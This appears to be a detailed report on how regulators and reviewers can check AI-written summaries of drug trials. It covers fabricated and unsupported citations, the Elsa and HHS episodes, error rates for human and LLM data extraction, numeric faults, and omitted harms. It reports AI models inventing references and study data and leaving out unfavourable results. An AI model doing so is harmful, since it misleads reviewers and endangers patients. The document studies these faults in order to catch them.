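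For drug X, the summary might state that an older drug cuts hospital admissions by 30% and cite a real trial. If the trial counted admissions and deaths together, the 30% applies to the combined outcome, and the older drug's effect on admissions alone could be much smaller. The reference would pass the first two checks. If the cited passage takes its figure from another study, the reviewer should check that study too, because the error may predate the summary.

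The last check is for retractions and newer versions. A model may have learned an article's findings before the journal retracted it, and a copy downloaded before the retraction will carry no warning. PubMed marks retracted articles and links many corrections to the original. The Retraction Watch database, which is free to search, covers many journals outside PubMed. Each search takes a minute or two. The reviewer also checks the issuing body's website for newer editions of guidelines, which may have changed the recommendation, and compares study reports with the latest versions in the submission. Repeating the retraction search shortly before signing the review is worthwhile, since months may have passed since the first one.

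### How often models get references wrong

Early models often invented references. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research Using Large Language Models* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) tested a later model, GPT-4o, by having it write six literature reviews and checking all 176 references. About 20% were fabricated, and 45% of the real ones contained errors, most often in the DOI.

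The fabrication rate depended heavily on the subject. About 6% of the references on major depression were fabricated, compared with 28% or 29% on binge eating and body dysmorphic disorder, which have a much smaller literature. We would expect this pattern if a model writes references from memory, because well-known papers appear many times in its training data, while obscure ones, including those on new drugs, appear rarely or never.

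Unsupported citations are more common, even when the model can search. In the SourceCheckup audit of medical answers, about 30% of the individual statements made by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from the sources it cited. Newer models still have the problem, as the 37% support rate for Claude Opus 5's quotes showed. That test was stricter, though, because it judged only the quoted words.

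People also cite works that do not support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined earlier studies of medical journals and found that about 17% of citations misreported their source, roughly half of them seriously. An unsupported citation is therefore poor evidence that a machine wrote the text. A reference to a nonexistent article attributed to a real researcher is much better evidence, because people seldom produce one by accident.

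Current models with search probably invent far fewer references than GPT-4o did in that test, but even a low rate matters in a long document. If 2% of references are fabricated, independently of one another, the probability that a literature summary with 50 references contains at least one fabricated reference is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Looking up a reference takes little time, so it makes sense to check that every one exists and to be selective, if at all, only about which passages to read.

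### Why retrieval helps more with one error than the other

A model without access to documents has to write references from what it learned in training about how references look, which surnames occur in a field and which journals publish on a subject. A mixture of real parts is therefore a likely output even if no such article exists. The HHS references fit this pattern well, with real researchers, real journals and titles close to real ones.

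In a retrieval system, the software stores each chunk of text with its title and identifier, so the model only has to copy these. A developer can also restrict the model to citing chunk numbers, which ordinary code then turns into full references. The code can reject any number that doesn't match a chunk. This design makes it very hard for the model to invent a reference.

Finding a study in a list of publications confirms that it exists, but not that it supports the claim. Retrieval may rank a passage that reports no effect on liver injuries as high as one that reports a fourfold increase, because both are about the same subject. When the model then paraphrases, it may drop a condition, merge two studies, or add something from its training and cite the nearest passage. The reference is genuine in all these cases. Software that compares claims with sources can find some of these errors, but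 this requires interpreting their meaning, while confirming that a study exists only requires matching the reference to a record.

Retrieval may make unsupported citations harder to notice, because a reader who clicks on a few references and finds real articles may not check whether they support the claims.

### Elsa and the invented studies

FDA employees told CNN in July 2025 that Elsa had made up studies. The FDA says Elsa cannot do this. The best argument for the FDA's position is that a retrieval tool, which draws its text from a library of agency documents and shows which ones it used, can cite those documents instead of making up references.

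That argument covers only the questions that Elsa answers from documents, and in its first weeks Elsa also answered some from built-in knowledge. An employee who asked it for studies on a subject without supplying any would have been making the kind of request for which models invent the most. For "cannot" to be true, software would also have to block every reference outside the library, and the FDA's public announcements describe no such block. The notice on Elsa's screen suggests otherwise, and Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, told CNN that the tool could hallucinate (produce false content) like other LLMs.

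The staff reports also have limits. They come mostly from unnamed employees, don't say how often Elsa invented studies, and concern a version that the FDA has since replaced, probably along with its underlying model. They are good evidence that Elsa invented studies in 2025, but they don't show how often it does so now. Version 4.0's link to HALO should help, though its web search may bring in less reliable sources.

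The FDA could find out fairly cheaply how often Elsa cites references that do not exist. Staff could ask it a few hundred typical questions, with and without documents, look up every reference and publish the share that does not exist. Even if every reference existed, this test would not measure how often the cited studies fail to support the claims, which is probably the larger problem in a tool that uses retrieval.

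### The 2025 health report

In May 2025, a federal commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that several of the studies the report cited did not exist, and one researcher said she had not written the paper listed under her name. The Washington Post counted at least 21 dead links among the 522 footnotes, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026). A dead link alone is weak evidence that a study was invented, because web pages move. But the Post also found that some of the web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to its citations, which is direct evidence that someone used the software for at least part of the work. The White House described the problems as formatting issues, and the government replaced the faulty references.

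### Hennepin County v. HHS

The grant notices of June 2026 led to a court ruling. Congress has funded grants to prevent teenage pregnancy since 2010 and provided $101 million for 2026. Three quarters of the money is for repeating programs that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest is for developing and testing new ones. In the notices, HHS required applicants for both kinds of grant to include abstinence education and to teach body literacy, by which it meant an understanding of how the healthy body functions. Three days after publishing the notices, HHS ended most of the existing grants. Hennepin County in Minnesota, King County in Washington State and two nonprofit organizations sued in July.

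As part of its scientific case, HHS wrote that girls who receive body literacy education are much more likely to remain abstinent, citing Klaus and Sinai. In a footnote, it described the Klaus report as showing that girls who had received this education started having sex later than their peers. HHS described no other work cited for the claim as making that comparison, and the legal assistant could not find the Klaus report.

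Judge Christopher Cooper ruled on 19 August 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) runs to 61 pages, and in it he found that the new policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for agency action without adequate reasoning. He gave several grounds:

- HHS had used terms so vague, such as "normalizing" sexual activity, that applicants could not tell what it had banned.
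- It had not dealt with evidence that teaching abstinence alone is generally ineffective.
- It had not explained why every applicant should teach body literacy, for which there seemed to be no proven programs.
- It had changed its earlier policy substantially without acknowledging or justifying the change.

Cooper mentioned the invented references in a single sentence, within the discussion of body literacy. He wrote that HHS had cited studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support its claims, and he called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He quoted Talmor's declaration that five of the seven articles could not be found as cited and that two of those five appeared to be completely made up. He did not describe any search of his own.

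He also made no finding that HHS had used AI. Public Citizen had argued that the errors made this a reasonable inference, and HHS did not rebut it. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) notes that the government had not defended the references at all. The government's lawyers had told the court that the emergency schedule left no room to discuss the merits fully. The inference is good because the references closely resemble the ones LLMs invent. But an HHS employee could have copied them from a text that someone else had generated with AI, and the opinion does not identify a tool or an author.

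News coverage gave the references more weight than the judge did. HealthDay's opening sentence presents them as the subject of the ruling. The other grounds would probably have been enough on their own, because the judge's main objection was that HHS had not explained its choices, and real references with the same content would not have explained them. Losing the references removed some of the little evidence HHS had offered.

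The ruling is also preliminary. Cooper decided only that the plaintiffs were likely to win, on a record that HHS had barely contested, and a fuller review of the agency's documents is still to come. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) grants the request in part and bars HHS from applying the new policy, including through the two notices, while the case continues. Cooper did not restore the grants that HHS had ended, because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had power over them. The case also concerned grant conditions, not product approval, so it leaves open how a court would treat a drug approval if the FDA's written review cited an invented study.

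Government lawyers soon had to address the ruling in a separate case, where they headed one section of *Defendants' Combined Reply re Motion to Dismiss* (2026) "Hennepin County Illustrates What This Case Lacks". In the original case, the plaintiffs asked the court on 2 September to hold the grant funds. HHS had planned to make its awards on 30 September, the last day of the federal budget year, so the plaintiffs probably feared that the money would lapse or go to others. The government responded to the motion on 11 September, and the plaintiffs replied on 16 September. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists no appeal or decision on the motion among the major filings up to that date.

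## Checking the numbers: methods from systematic review compared

A reference can be genuine and relevant while the number next to it is wrong. Suppose the summary reports 3 serious liver injuries on drug X and points to the correct table, but the model took the 3 from the placebo column. The reviewer can find this mistake only by going back to the table. Systematic reviewers routinely do this kind of work, and some have measured their error rates for more than twenty years.

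### Why systematic reviewers work under strict rules

A systematic review answers a question, such as whether melatonin helps people with sleep disorders, using all the studies the reviewers can find. They decide beforehand how to search, which studies to accept and how to judge them, which makes it harder to favor the studies they like. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate.

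Before calculating anything, systematic reviewers copy each study's details and results into a structured form, a step called data extraction. They then work mostly from the form and seldom reopen the reports, so a wrong figure is likely to go uncorrected. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines on using generative AI for systematic reviews, notes that one wrong or missing effect size can "silently corrupt" a meta-analysis.

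Extraction also takes more judgment than copying. A trial report may give hospital admissions at three months, six months and a year, both for all patients and for those who took every tablet, and two careful people can pick different figures. Reviewers therefore define each item in writing, try the form on a few studies, and usually have two people work on every report. The evidence for these strict rules is limited. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found only one study that compared different ways of using a second person.

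### Five protocols

Systematic reviewers now choose between two protocols that use only people and three that include LLMs.

1. Independent dual extraction by people. Two people fill in the form for the same study without seeing each other's entries. They compare the forms line by line, return to the report wherever they differ, and ask a third person if they can't agree.
2. Extraction by one person with verification by another. The first person fills in the form. The second looks up each entry in the report and corrects it, and the two discuss any change they dispute.
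3. Extraction by an LLM with human verification. The model receives the report and a definition of every item, and returns each value with a quote or page number. A person looks up each value and searches the report for anything the model left blank.
4. Independent extraction by an LLM and a person. The person completes the form before opening the model's version. Someone then compares the two and settles the differences from the report.
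5. Extraction by two LLMs, with a person settling the differences. Both models receive the same report and instructions in separate sessions. Software or a person compares their answers, and the person looks up only the items on which they differ.

A reviewer who starts by reading a finished AI summary can only verify its figures, because they can no longer extract them without knowing the model's answers. In the systematic review *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people avoided this by finishing their extraction before they looked at Claude Sonnet 4.5's output.

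### How often people make mistakes

Mathes and colleagues found only one comparison, *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues. Two pairs of people extracted data from the same 30 trials of melatonin. In one pair, both people extracted the data independently (dual extraction), while in the other, one person extracted the data and the other verified it. Compared with a reference version, 17.7% of the data had errors after verification and 14.5% after dual extraction. Dual extraction took 49 minutes longer on average.

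Verification left 21.7% more errors than dual extraction. Mathes and colleagues, who used extraction with verification themselves, call this relative difference a "risk difference" in their text, which would mean a gap of about 22 percentage points instead of 3. A note to their table labels it correctly.

A larger trial found an even smaller gap in error rates between verification and dual extraction. Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, had 26 pairs of people extract data from 48 studies, with each pair using several methods in turn. Counting both wrong and missing entries, they found errors in 17% of items with either ordinary verification or dual extraction. Verification took about 90 minutes per study, and dual extraction took 142. In the trial's final analysis, the error rates were 16% for verification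 and 15% for dual extraction.

*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) reports error rates from four studies: 34% to 36% for one person working alone, 16% to 24% with verification, and 14% to 16% with dual extraction. A second person seems to remove about half of the errors, and it matters much less whether that person verifies or extracts again. Experience may not help much. In one study that Mathes and colleagues describe, beginners and experts both made errors in about a quarter of the items, though the beginners were slower.

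Error rates are much higher when counted per trial than per entry. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, asked 100 people to extract counts of adverse events. They found errors in 60% to 65% of trials when one person extracted the data and in 40% to 45% after cross-checking. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked published reviews against their sources and could not reproduce the data for 17% of 10,386 trials. Reviews that reported a second extractor or checker did no better than the rest. This is weak evidence against the practice, because only one of the 201 reviews stated that a single person had extracted the data, and nearly all the others in the comparison group did not say how many people had.

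In a meta-analysis, the other studies often dilute an error in one study's data. The combined results of Buscemi and colleagues' two pairs hardly differed. But the decision on drug X rests mainly on one trial, so no other studies would dilute a wrong count.

### How often LLMs make mistakes

The most realistic test took place in six ongoing systematic reviews. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) had data from 63 studies extracted twice, once entirely by people, as usual, and once by a version of Claude with a person verifying its output. Adjudicators who did not know which process had produced which form then compared 9,341 items.

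| | LLM with human verification | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors, which could lead to false conclusions | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The AI-assisted process was therefore at least as accurate as the usual one and faster overall, although in the review of nerve blocks, AI-assisted extraction took a median of 85 minutes, compared with 60 for people alone. The error rates for both processes are probably too low, because the adjudicators returned to the articles only where the two forms differed and so would have missed any mistake that appeared in both.

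In an earlier test by Gartlehner's group, Claude, with no human verification, got 96.3% of 160 items right in ten trial articles that were free to read online. Four of its six errors were missed data, one was a rounding error, and in the sixth it invented the results of an entire treatment group. Accuracy fell to 91% in real reviews, even with a person verifying, which suggests that small tests on convenient articles overstate the models' accuracy.

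In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could replace one of two human extractors. They had GPT-4o answer 22 questions about each of 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls, repeated this in a second session, and compared the 484 answers with those two people had agreed on. They rated 92.4% of the answers correct, 5.2% false, and the rest incomplete or missing. This met the standard they had set in advance for a second extractor.

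Jensen and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's 5.2% error rate with the human error rates of 17.7% and 14.5% reported by Buscemi and colleagues. This comparison makes the model look too good. The human rates include omissions, and counting GPT-4o's incomplete answers raises its rate to 7.6%. The two studies also used different trials and questions. Jensen and colleagues attribute the 17.7% to a single rater, but it is the error rate after a second person had verified the data.

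Other studies roughly agree with these results. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues scored ChatGPT and Elicit, a research tool, at 89% to 92% on measures of accuracy and completeness. The tools made up 4% of the data. They suggest that one person and one AI tool each extract the data and a second person reconcile the two versions.

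Results differ more when the material varies. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports a two-year program covering 51,352 data points, with a median accuracy of 100% and a median completeness of 92%. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study from health economics, average accuracy was 73%. Differences in the instructions, the items and the strictness of the grading probably explain much of the gap, so an agency can't assume that a published error rate applies to its own tool.

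No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people either to verify data extracted by an LLM or to do independent dual extraction. Peng, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe such a trial in *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* and planned to publish the results in 2026, but none appear to be out yet. Most of the models in these studies are two or more generations old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

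### Which data fail most

Models do well on facts that a report states once in plain words, such as the country or the study design, but worse on results. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* tested three models from 2024 on 36 trials of sepsis treatment. Depending on the model, 82% to 92% of the background items were free of errors, but only 28% to 81% of the outcome data were. The grading exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a background item passed if about 80% of its content was right, while an outcome number had to be exact.

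The model that scored 28% mostly left outcome data out. When the researchers told it to look for problems in its answer and improve it, its score rose to 63%. The same instruction did little for the other two models.

Subgroup results are especially difficult. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to extract the results of a cancer trial in a single request. Of 12 rows, eight contained an error and two were missing. A system that used the same model but divided the work into steps got every row right. The example shows that a fairly recent model can still fail badly on one dense table and that how it is prompted matters, but the researchers chose it to promote their system, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

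Omission is the most common error in nearly all of these studies. The benchmark *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that three models extracted mostly correct information but left out important information. Prompts tailored to the task recovered some of what was missing. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, 83 of 164 errors were omissions, 49 were misreadings of the text or the task, and 14 were fabrications. Some of the omissions may be results that appear only in graphs, because the model in that study could not read images.

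The two-year program found more omissions in studies with many subgroups, a lot of data, or statistically non-significant findings. The non-significant findings matter most to a regulator, because a summary that leaves them out makes a drug look better than the trial did.

Models also have trouble when the report doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4o gave Jensen and colleagues more false answers in such cases, even though some of their questions first asked whether the study had collected the data. Its two sessions agreed on 98% of the items that the articles reported but on only 77% of those they didn't report.

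Questions that require interpretation are harder still. Mahmoudi, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of Large Language Models’ (ChatGPT) Performance in Data Extraction*, used GPT-4 to extract data from ten studies that modeled the spread of COVID-19. After seven rounds of prompt improvements, GPT-4 got 28 of 30 explicit facts right, but only 15 of 30 judgments about how the studies had treated human behavior. The two researchers had also disagreed more often on the judgments (11 times) than on the facts (6 times).

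A reviewer checking the summary of drug X should therefore start with the results tables, the subgroups and every item marked "not reported", and check the number of trial sites later.

### Errors that two extractors share

Comparing two extractions exposes an error only if the two differ. Suppose two extractors each get 5% of 400 items wrong, which is 20 items each. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.25% of the items (0.05 × 0.05), or about one of the 400. The comparison exposes the other 38 errors, 19 from each extractor.

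If half of each extractor's errors fall on the same items, ten items are wrong in both versions, and the comparison exposes only 20 errors. The two extractors disagree less often than before, so their work looks more reliable, although ten times as many errors may go undetected.

The number of items wrong in both versions is *N* × *p* × *s*, where *N* is the number of items, *p* is one extractor's error rate and *s* is the share of that extractor's errors that the other also makes. If the errors are independent, *s* equals the other extractor's error rate. Comparing the versions still exposes an item when the two wrong answers differ, so the formula gives an upper limit on the number of wrong items the comparison misses.

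A recent experiment makes it possible to estimate *s* for two models. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, gave both models the same instructions and eight articles on repeat knee ligament surgery in children. Each article had 48 items to extract, 384 in all. Two medical students had extracted the same data independently, and a surgical resident had checked the version they agreed on. The models took 27 and 36 minutes and together cost $3.22.

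Of 384 items, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 and Gemini 3 Pro on 21. If their errors had been independent, we would expect both to be wrong on about 1.4 items (25 × 21 / 384), but both were wrong on 15. Gemini was wrong on 60% of the items GPT got wrong, even though different companies built the models. On another 28 items, both answers were only partly correct, often because they lacked a detail such as a range or a percentage.

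A person who looked up only the items on which the two models' grades differed would have checked 26 items and missed up to 43 wrong or incomplete ones (11% of all items). The counts in Vivekanantha and colleagues' table add up to 339 items (88.3%) on which at least one model was fully correct, not the 365 (95.1%) that the team emphasizes. Even the correct figure is of limited use to a checker, who doesn't know in advance where both models have failed.

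Some of the 15 shared errors may be mistakes in the human version. Mahmoudi and colleagues rechecked their own coding wherever GPT-4 kept disagreeing with it, and in four cases GPT-4 was right. But two models are also likely to share real errors, because both may misread the same badly laid out table, follow the same vague instruction or lack the same supplement, and they have probably learned from much of the same text. Two runs of the same model are likely to share even more errors.

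Pairing models therefore finds some errors quickly, but it is a poor way to show that the remaining items are right. At the 60% rate, the comparison could miss 12 of one model's 20 errors in the 400 items. A person who looks up all 400 items and catches 80% of the errors misses four, though that takes far longer than looking up a few disagreements. For figures that could change the decision, someone should check the source even when both models agree.

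### Choosing a protocol for an AI summary

The figures below come from studies that define errors differently, so small differences between rows mean little. The figures for people come from Gartlehner and Saldanha and colleagues, those for verified LLM extraction from Gartlehner and colleagues, and those for two models from Vivekanantha and colleagues.

| Protocol | Errors caught | Time | Weak point |
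|---|---|---|---|
| Two people extract independently | Most individual slips; 14% to 16% of items still wrong | About 142 minutes per study | Expensive, and both can misread the same table |
| One person extracts, another verifies | Slightly fewer; 16% to 24% still wrong | About 90 minutes per study | The second person sees the answer first and may overlook a blank |
| An LLM extracts, a person verifies | About as many as people alone; 9% still wrong | About 84 minutes per study | The person may trust the model too much |
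| An LLM and a person extract independently | Slips that only one of them makes; final error rate unclear | One human extraction plus the time to settle differences | Fails if the person looks at the model's answers first |
| Two LLMs extract, a person settles differences | Only errors on which the models differ; up to 11% wrong or incomplete in both | Minutes per study, plus the time to settle differences | Shared errors stay hidden |

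For drug X, the reviewer can combine two of these methods. Before opening the summary, the reviewer takes the list of outcomes and harms and fills in the figures for the most important ones directly from the study report, which might take half an hour. The reviewer then compares these figures with those in the summary and checks the other claims by following their pointers.

If the company miscounted the liver injuries in its own table, the model and the reviewer will both copy the wrong number, so their numbers will match. A recount from the patient-level data can expose the mistake.

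### Common numeric faults and their signs

A number in a summary is correct only if it matches its labels: the study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and conditions of the analysis. *MetaRigor* (2026), which lists these labels, traces how a mismatch in one of them changed the statistics and carried through to the final report in the outputs of three automated systems. The table shows how four such faults might appear for drug X, with some additional invented figures.

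| Fault | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped arms (treatment groups) | 3 liver injuries on drug X and 12 on placebo | The direction contradicts the report's text or other safety tables |
| Wrong time point | 90 patients admitted on drug X within a year, when 90 is the six-month count | Another table has a higher count; a running total of patients can't fall over time |
| Wrong denominator | A liver injury rate of 0.63%, from 12 of the 1,900 patients who finished treatment | 12 divided by the full group of 2,000 is 0.6% |
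| Standard error read as standard deviation | A standard deviation of 0.34 for blood pressure | Patients' blood pressures can't be that similar |

Swapped arms can be hard to see when the groups are nearly the same size. Xu and colleagues cite a review that listed 53 patients on a drug combination and 55 on a single drug, when the trial had 55 on the combination and 53 on the single drug. Another review listed 482 patients with heart failure for a trial that had 68, because it used the number of patients who had stopped treatment due to side effects. If a number looks too high, it is worth searching the source for the same number in another row.

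Wrong denominators often come from confusing two groups of patients. An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in their assigned group, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the treatment plan. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes an automated system for systematic reviews, lists this confusion among the system's typical faults, along with reading the wrong table and picking the wrong main outcome. The system attaches a confidence score to each value, but nobody has calibrated the scores, so even values with high scores need checking.

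The standard deviation measures how much patients differ from one another, while the standard error measures how precisely a trial has estimated their average. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 in a group of 2,000 patients, the standard error is 15 / 44.7, or 0.34. Someone who mistakes 0.34 for the standard deviation will divide by 44.7 again and get 0.0075. Because a typical meta-analysis weights each study by one over the square of its standard error, the trial could then count up to 2,000 times as much as it should.

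Software can run several of these checks on the summary alone. It can divide every count by its group size and compare the result with the stated percentage. It can also test the interval around a risk ratio. The ratio lies in the middle of its interval on the logarithmic scale, so multiplying the two ends and taking the square root should give the ratio. For hospital admissions, the square root of 0.66 × 0.98 is 0.80, which matches the stated ratio. If the summary wrongly gave the upper end as 0.89, the result would be 0.77, and the reviewer would know that one of the three numbers was wrong. But if the model had copied the ratio and both ends from the per-protocol table, the numbers would be consistent, and the reviewer could find the mistake only by checking the title of that table.

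## Finding adverse events that the summary left out

Checks on references and numbers cover only what the summary includes. If the summary of drug X never mentions liver injuries, the reviewer can follow every reference and confirm all 400 claims without learning that 12 patients on the drug had liver injuries.

### Why a line-by-line check misses omissions

Two ratios describe how well a summary matches its sources:

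precision = correct claims in the summary / all claims in the summary

recall = needed facts in the summary / all needed facts in the sources

A line-by-line check of the summary measures precision. Recall is harder to measure because someone first has to work out from the sources what the summary should have included. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) make the same point about software in *OmitEHR*. A program that looks for false statements has a fixed set of claims to verify, but to find omissions it must first identify which facts matter.

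Deciding what counts as an omission takes judgment. A summary of a report with several thousand pages leaves out nearly all of it, mostly for good reason, and a missing fact is an omission only if the reader needed it. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians mark the omissions in the same documents, and the two mostly agreed. The group also ran a small study in which clinicians reviewed AI summaries 75 times. On their own, the clinicians noticed 50.4% of the omissions. With software that pointed to likely omissions, they noticed 60.3% themselves, and the clinicians and software together found 79%.

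A polished text may make readers less suspicious. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists named "absence of errors and omissions" as a feature of the summaries they suspected AI had written. But readers can't tell whether a summary has omissions unless they check the sources.

### Listing the harms first

Before opening the summary, the reviewer needs a full list of adverse events to check it against. The list of outcomes that the reviewer wrote before generating the summary is a start, but it contains only the harms that someone expected. The reviewer also needs a second list, taken from the trial's results.

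1. Find the safety tables in the study report and note how many patients in each group received at least one dose. This is the usual denominator for harms.
2. For each group, copy the number of patients who died, who had a serious adverse event, and who stopped treatment because of an adverse event. A serious event is one that kills, threatens life, puts the patient in hospital or causes lasting disability or a birth defect.
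3. Copy the figures for every event of special interest, meaning a harm that the company tracked closely because of earlier evidence, such as liver damage in animals.
4. Read the full table of serious events, including those that happened only once, and put terms that may describe the same harm next to each other.
5. Note the period covered and how long after the last dose the investigators kept counting.
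6. Open the summary and mark each row of the list as present with the right numbers, mentioned without numbers, or absent.
7. Look up any harm that is in the summary but not on the list, since the list may have gaps too.
8. Add the missing harms to the summary, or write down why they don't matter.

The reviewer should use the tables of all adverse events rather than the shorter table of "treatment-related" events that many reports also have. The shorter table contains only the events that the investigators blamed on the drug. If they blamed it for five of 12 liver injuries, a summary based on that table will report only five. Randomization makes the investigators' judgment unnecessary, because a real effect will show up as a difference between the groups.

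For drug X, the finished comparison might look like this. The first three rows are new invented figures.

| Harm | Drug X (2,000 patients) | Placebo (2,000 patients) | In the AI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30 (1.5%) | 32 (1.6%) | Present, correct |
| Any serious adverse event | 300 (15%) | 320 (16%) | Present, correct |
| Stopped treatment because of an adverse event | 50 (2.5%) | 34 (1.7%) | "Well tolerated" |
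| Serious liver injury | 12 (0.6%) | 3 (0.15%) | Absent |

Both numerical statements in this summary are true, and together they are reassuring because slightly fewer patients had a serious event on the drug than on placebo. The drug group's total includes the nine extra liver injuries, but the drug prevented enough other serious events to more than offset them in the total. A reviewer should therefore read the individual adverse event terms even when the totals are balanced.

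Calling a treatment "well tolerated" is a common way to obscure a harm without omitting it entirely. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) warn against such phrases and the word "safe" in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, because they can suggest that a treatment causes no harm. A checklist in *Gavel* (2026) has one item for whether a summary names a harm and another for whether it gives the direction of the effect. The sentence "Investigators monitored liver function throughout the trial" would meet only the first.

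### Grouping event terms

The summary can omit the 12 injuries because of how the company recorded them. Investigators describe each event in their own words, and the company then assigns it a standard term, usually from a dictionary called MedDRA. The dictionary has more than 20,000 terms, so similar injuries often get different ones.

| Term | Drug X | Placebo | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
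| Hepatitis | 4 (0.2%) | 1 (0.05%) | 4.0 (0.45 to 36) |
| Hepatocellular injury | 5 (0.25%) | 2 (0.1%) | 2.5 (0.49 to 13) |
| Acute hepatic failure | 3 (0.15%) | 0 | Cannot be calculated |
| Any of the three | 12 (0.6%) | 3 (0.15%) | 4.0 (1.1 to 14) |

Companies often include a table of adverse events that occurred in at least 1% of patients. None of the three terms comes close to 1%, so the table omits them, and a model that summarizes the table correctly will leave them out too. The model will also leave them out if the reviewer asks for "the common adverse events".

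When each term is analyzed separately, the differences could also be due to chance. The intervals for hepatitis and hepatocellular injury both include 1, and a ratio with zero in the denominator is undefined. Grouping the terms gives stronger evidence. By the same method as for hospital admissions, the standard error is the square root of 1/12 − 1/2,000 + 1/3 − 1/2,000, or about 0.645, which gives an interval of 1.1 to 14, which excludes 1.

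A second calculation shows this more directly. If the drug had no effect, each of the 15 injured patients would be equally likely to be in either group, as in 15 coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, is 2 × (455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 2¹⁵, or about 3.5%. This is fairly good evidence of a harm but not proof.

Grouping does not solve the threshold problem, because a grouped rate of 0.6% is still below a 1% threshold. Junqueira and colleagues recommend that trial reports use no threshold and put the full data in a supplement. A short summary can't do that, because a trial of 4,000 people will produce hundreds of rare adverse event terms, most of them trivial. A reasonable compromise is to allow a threshold for minor events but not for deaths, serious events or events of special interest.

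Adding up the rows for a group of related terms can count one person twice, because a patient whose hepatitis leads to liver failure may appear under both terms. The reviewer needs the number of different patients, which is available from the listings or the patient-level data. For drug X, the 12 cases are 12 different patients. A reviewer grouping related terms may also miss some because they are far apart in the tables. For example, MedDRA puts abnormal liver tests under "Investigations" and most liver diseases under "Hepatobiliary disorders".

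A group can also be too broad. Junqueira and colleagues note that investigators can obscure an important harm by combining it with lesser ones, for example by counting bleeding together with bruising. Suppose that 140 other patients on drug X and 145 on placebo had mild, temporary rises in liver enzymes. A category called "liver events" would then contain 152 patients on the drug and 148 on placebo, and its risk ratio of 1.03 would hide the fourfold increase.

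The reviewer should therefore choose the groups before looking at the counts. Someone who tries 20 unrelated groupings, each with a 3.5% probability of a split this uneven by chance, has about an even chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.965²⁰ is 51%). MedDRA has ready-made groups for this purpose, called Standardised MedDRA Queries, including one for liver disorders that drugs may cause. A worrying pattern in an unplanned group is still worth following up, but the reviewer should note that they chose the group after seeing the counts.

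### How often models leave things out

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gives a good idea of how omissions compare with false statements. Four models and a panel of experts answered the same questions about 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. The researchers combined three experts' answers for each paper and compared 75 of the models' written answers with these combined answers.

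| Model | Omissions | False or distorted statements | Correct additions that the experts had not made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 | 62 |

The two stronger models made no false statements but left out as much as the weaker ones. A reviewer who tested only for false statements would conclude that GPT-5 was close to perfect. The omission counts overstate the problem, because the standard was everything that any of three experts had mentioned, which no single expert would have met, and most of the missing points were minor. The more serious omissions concerned methods, such as whether the study had enough participants. The models also tended to omit the same things, so comparing two of them would have exposed few of these gaps.

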